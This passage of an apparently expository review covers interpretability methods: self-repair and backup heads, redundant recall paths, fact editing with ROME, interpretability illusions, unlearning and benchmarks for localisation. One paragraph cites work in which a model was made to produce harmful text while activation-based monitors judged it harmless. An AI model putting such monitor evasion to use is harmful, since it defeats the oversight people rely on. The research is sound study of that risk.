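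The 2026 studies also find a smaller role for normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to it. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation divisors at their normal values, the backups retained about 80% of their increase in importance. The type of intervention may explain part of the difference from the earlier 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with another normal one does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

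The four models are newer than the Chinchilla model but about the same size, so it remains unclear how much self-repair occurs in much larger models.

### Redundant paths in factual recall

The studies so far mostly concern the last stages of a prediction. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* reports redundancy earlier, in the layers that process the subject's name. The experiments used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

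One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German". The method, iterative patching, lets only a few chosen layers process "Angela Merkel". The skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", it does not need the skipped layers. The search skips as many layers as it can at each step and stops when the name needs no further processing.

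The resulting paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen. When the search could also use deeper layers, it found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended nine or ten layers later on average. For about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path also worked when joined to the end of the other.

Each layer on such a path is necessary only while the other layers have the wrong information, so ablating one in a normal run might change nothing. The paper acknowledges that its experiments can't show whether the model uses the alternative paths when nobody intervenes. The method also partly determines where those paths end. In Llama, they ended around layer 18 instead of layer 14 when the skipped layers received a copy of an earlier "Angela Merkel" state rather than Bill Gates's activations.

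### Ablating components together

The most direct remedy for redundancy is to ablate components jointly and compare the result with their separate effects. The difference is the interaction term:

$$I(A, B) = \text{loss}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{loss}(A) - \text{loss}(B)$$

For the backup in the first table, the joint loss minus the two separate losses is 2.0 − 0.6 − 0 = 1.4. For the counterweight, whose removal raises the logit, it is 0.6 − 0.6 − (−1.4) = 1.4. This term measures how strongly the two heads depend on each other, but we need the separate losses to tell a backup from a counterweight. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

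Testing pairs of components is not always enough. If any one of three components can produce a behaviour, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The number of combinations also grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete. A complete circuit should behave like the full model when any set of its heads is removed from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. They found no serious discrepancy when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They also built subsets to remove by adding one head at a time, choosing heads to make the discrepancy as large as possible. With some of these subsets removed, the circuit and the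 model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed several classes of head and had no obvious interpretation.

Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed by starting from a known set of components. They measure every other head's effect before and after removing that set, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This takes two runs per head on each input and captures interactions of every order between the head and the set. When they removed the three name movers, a documented backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other trios that did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the result was not just due to general damage.

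The method requires researchers to already know the main components. It also worked less well in twelve further tests covering four mechanisms, where the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12.

### Holding later components fixed

We can also prevent self-repair by holding all later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. In the opening example, the measured loss then becomes 2.0, which is the direct effect. But the direct effect leaves out whatever a component does through later ones, so this method can badly underestimate the importance of early components.

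Holding only some components fixed avoids part of this problem. Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping the normalisation constant, or using path patching to change only the signal along one chosen path. The researcher must then decide in advance which later changes count as repair and which are part of how the model normally uses the component.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a network, imagine switching the components on one at a time, in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when it comes on:

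$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, $T$ is a set of components already on, and $v(T)$ is the score with only those components on.

Suppose that either of two components can produce a behaviour on its own, and that the behaviour scores 1 when present and 0 when absent. Removing just one component leaves the score at 1, so ablation gives each an importance of 0. The Shapley value averages what each component adds over both orders of adding them. Whichever is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2.

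The table compares this pair with two others.

| | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Interaction term | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |

Shapley values divide the whole score among the components and give interchangeable components credit. But they are the same for all three pairs, so they can't show whether the components duplicate each other, have effects that add up, or depend on each other. They also credit components for what they do in situations that never arise in a normal run. In the opening example, the backup gets 0.7 and the first head 1.3, even though the backup contributes only when the first head is missing.

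An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of components, about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers can average over a sample of removal orders instead, but most combinations involve switching off many components at once, which may put the network in states it never normally reaches.

### What redundancy means for responsibility

One response to these findings is that no single component is responsible. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* takes this view of factual recall and calls the idea that specific MLP layers store facts simplistic and misleading. The finding that recalling one fact takes several layers supports this directly. The alternative paths are weaker support, because a component can be responsible for a behaviour in a normal run even if others could replace it. A radio with a backup battery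 keeps playing when unplugged, but it was running on mains power until then. Similarly, the name movers supply "Mary" in a normal run, even though other heads could have done so.

McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the original layer or the compensating ones are responsible for the behaviour. They suggest looking to theories of actual causality, which deal with what caused a particular outcome. The choice depends on the purpose. An explanation of a normal run should name the original component, but stopping the behaviour also requires dealing with the components that compensate for it.

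Another response is to treat the whole group as the component. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text without an ablation. They also began to do so on the John-and-Mary task when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. This suggests that the two classes do the same job and that the first heads able to do it leave less for the others. Grouping them is then reasonable, but researchers should fix the group's membership in advance and compare it with other groups of the same size. If they keep adding heads until ablation stops the behaviour, they will always end up with a "responsible" group.

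The most sceptical response is based on multiple realisability, the idea in philosophy of mind that different physical states can produce the same mental state. Pain, for example, might arise from different processes in humans and octopuses. Some AI safety researchers argue that if a network can produce a behaviour in many ways, finding one mechanism does little to help us predict or prevent the behaviour. They cite the Hydra effect and experiments by Bailey and colleagues (2024), who found ways to make a model produce harmful text while monitoring systems classified its internal activations as harmless.

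Backup components are a serious objection to the claim that blocking one component will prevent a behaviour, especially if someone is looking for a way around the block. They are a weaker objection to an explanation of how a model answered a particular set of prompts. Gong and colleagues identified most of the backups in GPT-2 small, and Ahmad and colleagues predicted how later components would respond to a weaker signal. Such explanations may become unmanageable if a behaviour has many alternative paths. For factual recall, the iterative search looked for only one alternative path per fact, so the true number could be much higher.

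## Does changing a behaviour at a component show that it is located there?

Researchers often check a localisation claim by editing. They find a component with a probe, an ablation or a trace, then change it. If the behaviour changes as intended, they conclude that it is located there. This conclusion follows only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere in the network. That is plausible, since it should be hard to rewrite a fact without knowing where the model stores it, but few studies check.

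### Rewriting a fact with ROME

The method that Meng and colleagues used to move the Space Needle to Paris is called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP as a lookup memory, whose second weight matrix $W$ returns a value for each key, and it works in three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging the MLP's hidden activations at the last subject token over 50 short random texts that end with the landmark's name.
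2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. A penalty discourages values that change what the model says the Space Needle is.
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs its other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit can avoid them. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. If we ignore $C$ and give every key a length of 1, the edit moves the output for another key $k$ by $k_* \cdot k$ times the full change. The Space Needle gets all of the change, a landmark with a perpendicular key gets none, and a landmark whose key has a dot product of 0.3 with $k_*$ gets 30% of it.

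The method works well. It was tested with 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true answer with a false one. After editing, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

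Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best to paraphrases when made at the last subject token, around layer 18, close to where the average trace peaked. They took this match as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

### Tracing scores and edit success, fact by fact

The match is between two averages over many facts, and individual facts can differ a lot from those averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For many of these facts, the trace peaked well outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

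They traced every fact by restoring five MLPs at a time, and took the highest score at each layer across all tokens. Then they used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, at nine different layers in turn, and measured success by the rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 90% scores $0.88/0.98 \approx 0.90$.

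If edits worked by changing what a layer stores, a fact with a high tracing score at a layer should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing score and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The table shows how well each kind of information predicts the rewrite score.

| Information | Share of the variance explained |
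|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing score | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

For someone who already knows the layer, the tracing score adds 0.1 percentage points.

That figure partly reflects how easily ROME succeeds. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts to predict. The results for paraphrased prompts are more informative because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, which left far more for the tracing score to explain. Adding the tracing score raised the variance explained by only 2.4 percentage points.

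Hase and colleagues also tried to give localisation a better chance of predicting edit success. When they looked separately at 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, the tracing score added 0.2 points. They then replaced tracing with an ablation, setting the outputs of five MLPs to zero at the subject's tokens and measuring how much of the answer's probability this removed. This did not predict edit success either, so the problem isn't limited to causal tracing.

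Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems, some much closer to what tracing does. They tried four methods on each problem: ROME, a method related to ROME that spreads the change over five layers, ordinary training restricted to one layer, and ordinary training restricted to five. The table uses their example, the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

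| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
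| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing. Even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using causal tracing to choose the layer. The result for erasure is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is ought to help most with removing it.

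### Overriding a fact from somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has gathered in others. Suppose that five MLPs in the middle layers each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle" through the residual stream, and that a sixth, several layers later, adds nothing. Restoring the sixth MLP in a corrupted run would have no effect, so its tracing score is zero. If we edit it to add 8 to the logit of "Paris", the model answers "Paris", although the other five still add a total of 5 to the logit of "Seattle". We could also make the sixth MLP subtract 5 from the logit of "Seattle", which would look like erasing the fact.

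They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. If they are, a successful edit shows only that an MLP *can* hold the fact.

Neither Meng and colleagues nor Hase and colleagues have tested how interchangeable a transformer's layers are, and they disagree about what to expect. Meng and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2021) as evidence that changing the order of the layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which makes it puzzling that edits work at so many depths. Both could be right if swapping layers does damage only when they are far apart.

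One defence of causal tracing is that it is meant to find information in activations, not weights to edit. Hase and colleagues accept this and don't think their results refute the traces. They point out that tracing drew attention to the last subject token, and that ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens. Localisation may therefore help researchers choose a token or a type of component even if it can't help them choose a layer.

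If causal tracing and editing test different things, however, a successful edit can't confirm a trace, and Meng and colleagues used ROME for that purpose. The evidence is also limited to short English prompts about facts and to two models, neither with more than 6 billion weights.

### Truthfulness at sixteen heads

ROME succeeds at most layers, so its success at any one layer is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that seemingly much better evidence, an edit that works at the chosen components and fails at random ones, can also be misleading.

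The researchers began by repeating a well-known experiment on truthfulness. They gave Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), true and false answers to questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe to tell from the head's activations whether the answer was true, and they selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To edit a head, they added a fixed vector to its output, pointing from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.

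A model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful, so the main score multiplies the average truthfulness of the answers by their average informativeness. Editing the 16 selected heads raised this score. The researchers also drew 16 heads at random, edited them in the same way, and repeated this 16 times. Editing the selected heads worked significantly better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

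The comparison between selected and random heads is flawed because the same activations determine both which heads are selected and how they are edited. If a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate, and the vector computed from that small difference will be mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have done badly because their edits were poor.

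Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edit to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely, relative to the original model. In a given layer, it changes the residual stream $r$ to

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

Here $H$ is the chosen set of heads, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream, and $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer. Training sets the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. The vector $b_h$ replaces the fixed vector in the simple edit, and $a \cdot o$ makes the strength of the edit depend on the input.

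With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training the output weights of every attention block in the model. The random sets of heads that had seemed useless earlier often did just as well. Without that comparison, the first result would have been excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

Sixteen heads might be enough to impose any behaviour on the model, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test with one head at a time. They drew 24 heads at random and found 5 that matched the best result, none of which had an accurate probe.

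Five out of 24 would correspond to about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from roughly 90 to 410. Suppose only one head is responsible for truthfulness and editing it always works. If a fifth of the other heads pass the same test, a head that passes has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being the responsible one, unless we have some other reason to suspect it.

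The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds, because only $b_h$ is restricted to the chosen heads. The edit writes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it may succeed partly by using information from the other heads.

These experiments refute the claim that the 16 heads are special places to control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch didn't ablate the heads, so it remains open whether the unedited model uses them. A trained edit can add a new source of truthful answers without changing the old one. Similarly, connecting a second receiver to a radio's speaker or amplifier can make it play the news, but doesn't show where the radio's own tuner is.

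Editing the selected heads did work slightly better than editing random heads on one measure, the probability the model assigned to true answers. This measure used a fixed list of answers rather than answers the model wrote itself. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads might be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it generates, but they caution that this is not rigorous evidence.

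They conclude that successful edits alone provide little or no evidence of location, for any behaviour. One example can't establish how often that is true, but it shows that outperforming random components is not enough evidence of location if the edit itself favours the selected ones.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

Patching along a single direction instead of a whole component can also mislead researchers, because it can create a causal pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a small network. The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and multiplies them by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$, so the network copies its input.

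Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, so it is *disconnected*. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*.

Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from a run on $x = 3$. The two sets of hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$. To patch only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, we measure how far apart the two runs are along $v$ and move the first run by that distance:

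$$(2, 0, 2) \cdot v = \sqrt{2}, \qquad (1, 0, 1) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (2, 1, 1)$$

The output becomes $0 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$, exactly as if the input had been 3.

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

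Patching all of units 1 and 2 does not change the output, but patching one direction made from them changes it as much as patching unit 3 does. Unit 1 supplies the difference between the inputs. Because the direction combines the two units, that difference also sets unit 2 to 1, a value it never has in a normal run, which changes the output. Someone who saw only the last row could conclude that the network represents $x$ along $v$ and uses it there.

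A transformer's MLPs have many disconnected directions, along which changing the activations has no effect on the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so the output weights map at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space to zero.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in the sentences about John and Mary. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, steer the name movers mainly by signalling which of the two names came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the desired way. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the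 right and the wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
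| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results follow the pattern of the small network. The direction has a sizeable effect, but most of it vanishes without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything after it, so for this comparison the researchers removed the part that the three main name-mover heads cannot use in directing their attention.)

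When the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, a direction could still be found, and its effect was even stronger than with the trained weights. This is the best evidence that the direction is misleading, because a patch that works in an MLP with random weights can't show what the MLP learned in training.

The same mechanism helps explain why ROME works at so many layers. A rank-one edit adds the vector $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to an MLP's output, where $x$ is the MLP's hidden activation, $b$ detects the subject and $a$ pushes towards the new answer. Patching along a direction also adds a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the activation. An edit therefore needs only a pattern in the MLP's hidden activation that distinguishes the Space Needle from other subjects, and an output that makes later layers produce "Paris". Many MLPs can provide both, whether or not they normally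 help recall the fact.

Makelov and colleagues checked the connection in GPT-2 XL by constructing, for each ROME edit, the closest intervention along a single direction. The edits and interventions were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. In their view, the illusion is the belief that a successful edit shows where the fact was stored. They don't call the edits illusory, since an edit is meant to change the model.

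### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They first object to the test that removes a direction's disconnected part, because a direction that everyone agrees is genuine can fail it.

Wu and colleagues use unit 3 of the small network, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, as their example. Lowering unit 2 by 1 and raising unit 3 by 2 leaves the output the same, so this combination is disconnected from the output. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ lies partly along this combination, and removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues patch along this remaining direction, the output moves only 20% of the way to its new value. In the example above, it would go from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3.

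That figure depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction using a vector of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter than that. Rescaling it to length 1 changes the patched units to $(1, 0.8, 1.4)$, so the output is $2 \cdot 0.8 + 1.4 = 3$. In this network, rescaling therefore removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger.

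The rescaled test still doesn't support the original argument, because the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ now passes too. This network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and every direction with any effect reduces to that one when we remove its disconnected part. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction keeps. The small network therefore shows how the problem can arise, but the test can't detect it there. The test can be more useful in GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

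A deeper objection is that whether a direction is genuine or misleading depends on how we describe the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ can take the role of unit 3. They reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components, which seem to have different functions. This reply is reasonable if the question is whether a behaviour belongs to a particular MLP, because that question already assumes the boundaries between components.

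Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The trained direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, while in their own work DAS regularly finds directions that succeed around 85% of the time. They take this to mean that the search found nothing, not that it found something deceptive. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half of the logit difference is a lot for one component, since three such components together would reliably change the answer.

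The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one prompt may simply impose the answer "Rome", and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues would require a direction to work on facts it was not trained on. The experiment with John and Mary meets this standard because its test sentences had new names, objects and places.

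Both groups nevertheless agree about where GPT-2 small handles the order of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and concluded that the MLPs carry hardly any of this information, which emerges mainly from the attention block in layer 8. A trained direction in that block flipped about 48% of answers. A direction in any single head of the block flipped none, and one spanning the two most important heads flipped less than 20%. The groups therefore disagree about what to call the direction in the MLP, but neither would use it as evidence that the MLP is responsible.

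### Removing knowledge from a model

The location of the old fact may not matter for editing, because a new answer can override it. It might matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous instructions, while preserving the rest. In the example with six MLPs, subtracting 5 from the logit of "Seattle" hides the fact but leaves the weights that produce it intact. Hase and colleagues measured erasure by the probability of the answer, so their results can't show whether an edit removed a fact or only suppressed it.

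Some unlearning methods rely on localisation. *SIMU* (2025) describes the general approach as identifying the parts of a model that matter most for the unwanted knowledge, then training only those parts to forget it. The parts may be layers found by causal tracing, or weights and neurons chosen by how strongly they affect the model's performance on the material to be forgotten.

The results so far give little support to this approach. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that success in unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. This could be because location does not matter for unlearning, or because it does matter but the methods picked the wrong parameters.

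To tell these apart, researchers need to know where the knowledge is. A second localisation method can't establish this, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* also notes that such methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts, so their results are a poor standard for locating any one text.

*LACUNA* avoids the circularity by choosing, before the model sees the new information, which weights will store it. It selects individual weights, whereas an earlier attempt to plant knowledge this way worked with whole neurons. That attempt updated only the selected weights, without also training the model on general language at the same time.

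When the weights that store a piece of information are known, researchers can test whether a localisation method finds them and, separately, whether unlearning works better when it changes those weights than when it changes others. If knowing the true location gave no advantage, better localisation methods would not help unlearning either.

Knowing exactly where knowledge is located might not be enough to remove it cleanly, because the same weights may also support knowledge that the model should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. With all three methods tested, models with less entangled representations forgot the target material with less damage to the rest. This fits the pruning experiments by Michaud and colleagues, in which networks trained on the same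 task differed in how entangled their skills were. How cleanly a model can forget something therefore depends on both where that knowledge is and how much it shares with the rest of the network.

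## How can a localisation claim be tested?

*LACUNA* plants information in chosen weights, so researchers can check whether a localisation method finds it there. They can run a similar check on any system they already understand. If a method gives wrong answers in these tests, we have little reason to trust it on a language model, where nobody can look up the right answer.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

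Engineers understand early microprocessors at every level, from the flow of a program down to single transistors. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of one of them, the MOS 6502. They treated starting each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a behaviour, then removed one of the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors at a time and recorded which games still started.

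Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. By subtraction, the other 385 each stopped one or two games. Some stopped only one, but that doesn't justify calling them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, even though a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders form a perfect double dissociation.

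Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that calculates a sum above 127 while starting up. A transistor that handles the highest digit of an eight-digit binary sum would then be necessary for Donkey Kong alone. A fourth game that needed such a sum would also fail without that transistor.

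The lesion experiment measured the transistor's effect correctly, but it was a mistake to label the transistor as specific to one game. Three games are too few to establish specificity, and each uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, at every step. Researchers who study language models can get closer to this with prompts that differ in only one respect.

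Recording activity misled them as well. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. Probing a neural network could mislead researchers in the same way.

Trained networks reuse parts, as processors do, although a processor's designers deliberately used the same small parts for every program. Some of the induction heads that copy random sequences also match a sentence with its translations, so someone who tested only translation could easily call them translation heads.

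### Planting a text in known weights

Chang and colleagues (2024) built two benchmarks for methods that look for the neurons in which a language model has memorised a sequence. For the first, they write a new sequence into a small set of weights and check whether a method finds those weights. The second uses sequences that the model memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows which neurons are the right answer for these, so they switch off the neurons that a method selects and measure whether the model stops reproducing the chosen sequence but still reproduces others.

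*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises results in which methods adapted from pruning, such as Hard Concrete, looked promising at finding neurons that matter for a memorised sequence. But switching off those neurons often damaged the model's memory of other sequences. The methods were therefore better at finding neurons necessary for a sequence than at finding ones specific to that sequence.

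This may be because the methods select neurons that many sequences share when more specific ones exist, or because the model stores its sequences in overlapping neurons, in which case no method could do much better. The planted sequences help to separate these explanations because each was confined to a small set of weights, so a specific answer exists. They may not be typical, though, since ordinary training doesn't confine sequences in this way.

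The way neurons are switched off could also make a good method look unspecific. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which reuses the procedure, ranks the neurons in each layer by their scores and switches off the same proportion in every layer. If one layer held the whole sequence, the procedure would still switch off neurons in all the others, which might make the model forget other sequences.

### When many explanations pass the same test

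Researchers can check whether a method finds the right location by testing it on a model where they planted the answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual criteria. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and count how many met the criteria.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

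In the first, they listed every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that implement it. A match counted as perfect if patching the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They tried two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, and the other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

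Redundant components can make the number of perfect circuits large. If each of three components can produce a behaviour alone, every group that contains at least one of them passes the circuit test, which gives seven perfect circuits. With six such components there are 63.

For interpretations, suppose a neuron has these activations:

| Inputs A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
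| Activation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If we count any activation above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes A OR B. With a threshold of 0.8 it computes A AND B, and with a threshold of 0.55 it copies A. We can rule out some combinations of thresholds, but often not all, by checking how later neurons use the activation.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match to an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

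These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one is the other plus an idle connection. Running a circuit by itself also tests only whether it is sufficient, and testing whether it is necessary would eliminate some candidates. But the second approach did intervene in the full network, and 159 matches remained.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues did train a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

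Whether an explanation has to be unique is an open question. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, and Wu and colleagues defended their trained directions on this basis. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

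Non-uniqueness affects some localisation claims more than others. Whether ablating a certain neuron changes the output doesn't depend on how many interpretations fit the evidence. The claim that the neuron computes OR is less secure, because the same evidence may also support AND. The claim that it is *the* neuron responsible implies that no other candidate is equally good, so finding one refutes it.

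### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers can't list every candidate for a behaviour of a real language model, but they can compare methods on the same tasks with the same score. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in which Mueller and colleagues compared ablation methods, has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find a particular variable, such as the digit carried in a sum.

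A method in the circuit track ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size, from the top 0.1% of connections up to all of them, and patches everything outside each circuit with activations from a different input. Let $f(k)$ be the share of the model's normal performance that survives when the circuit contains a fraction $k$ of the connections. The two scores are

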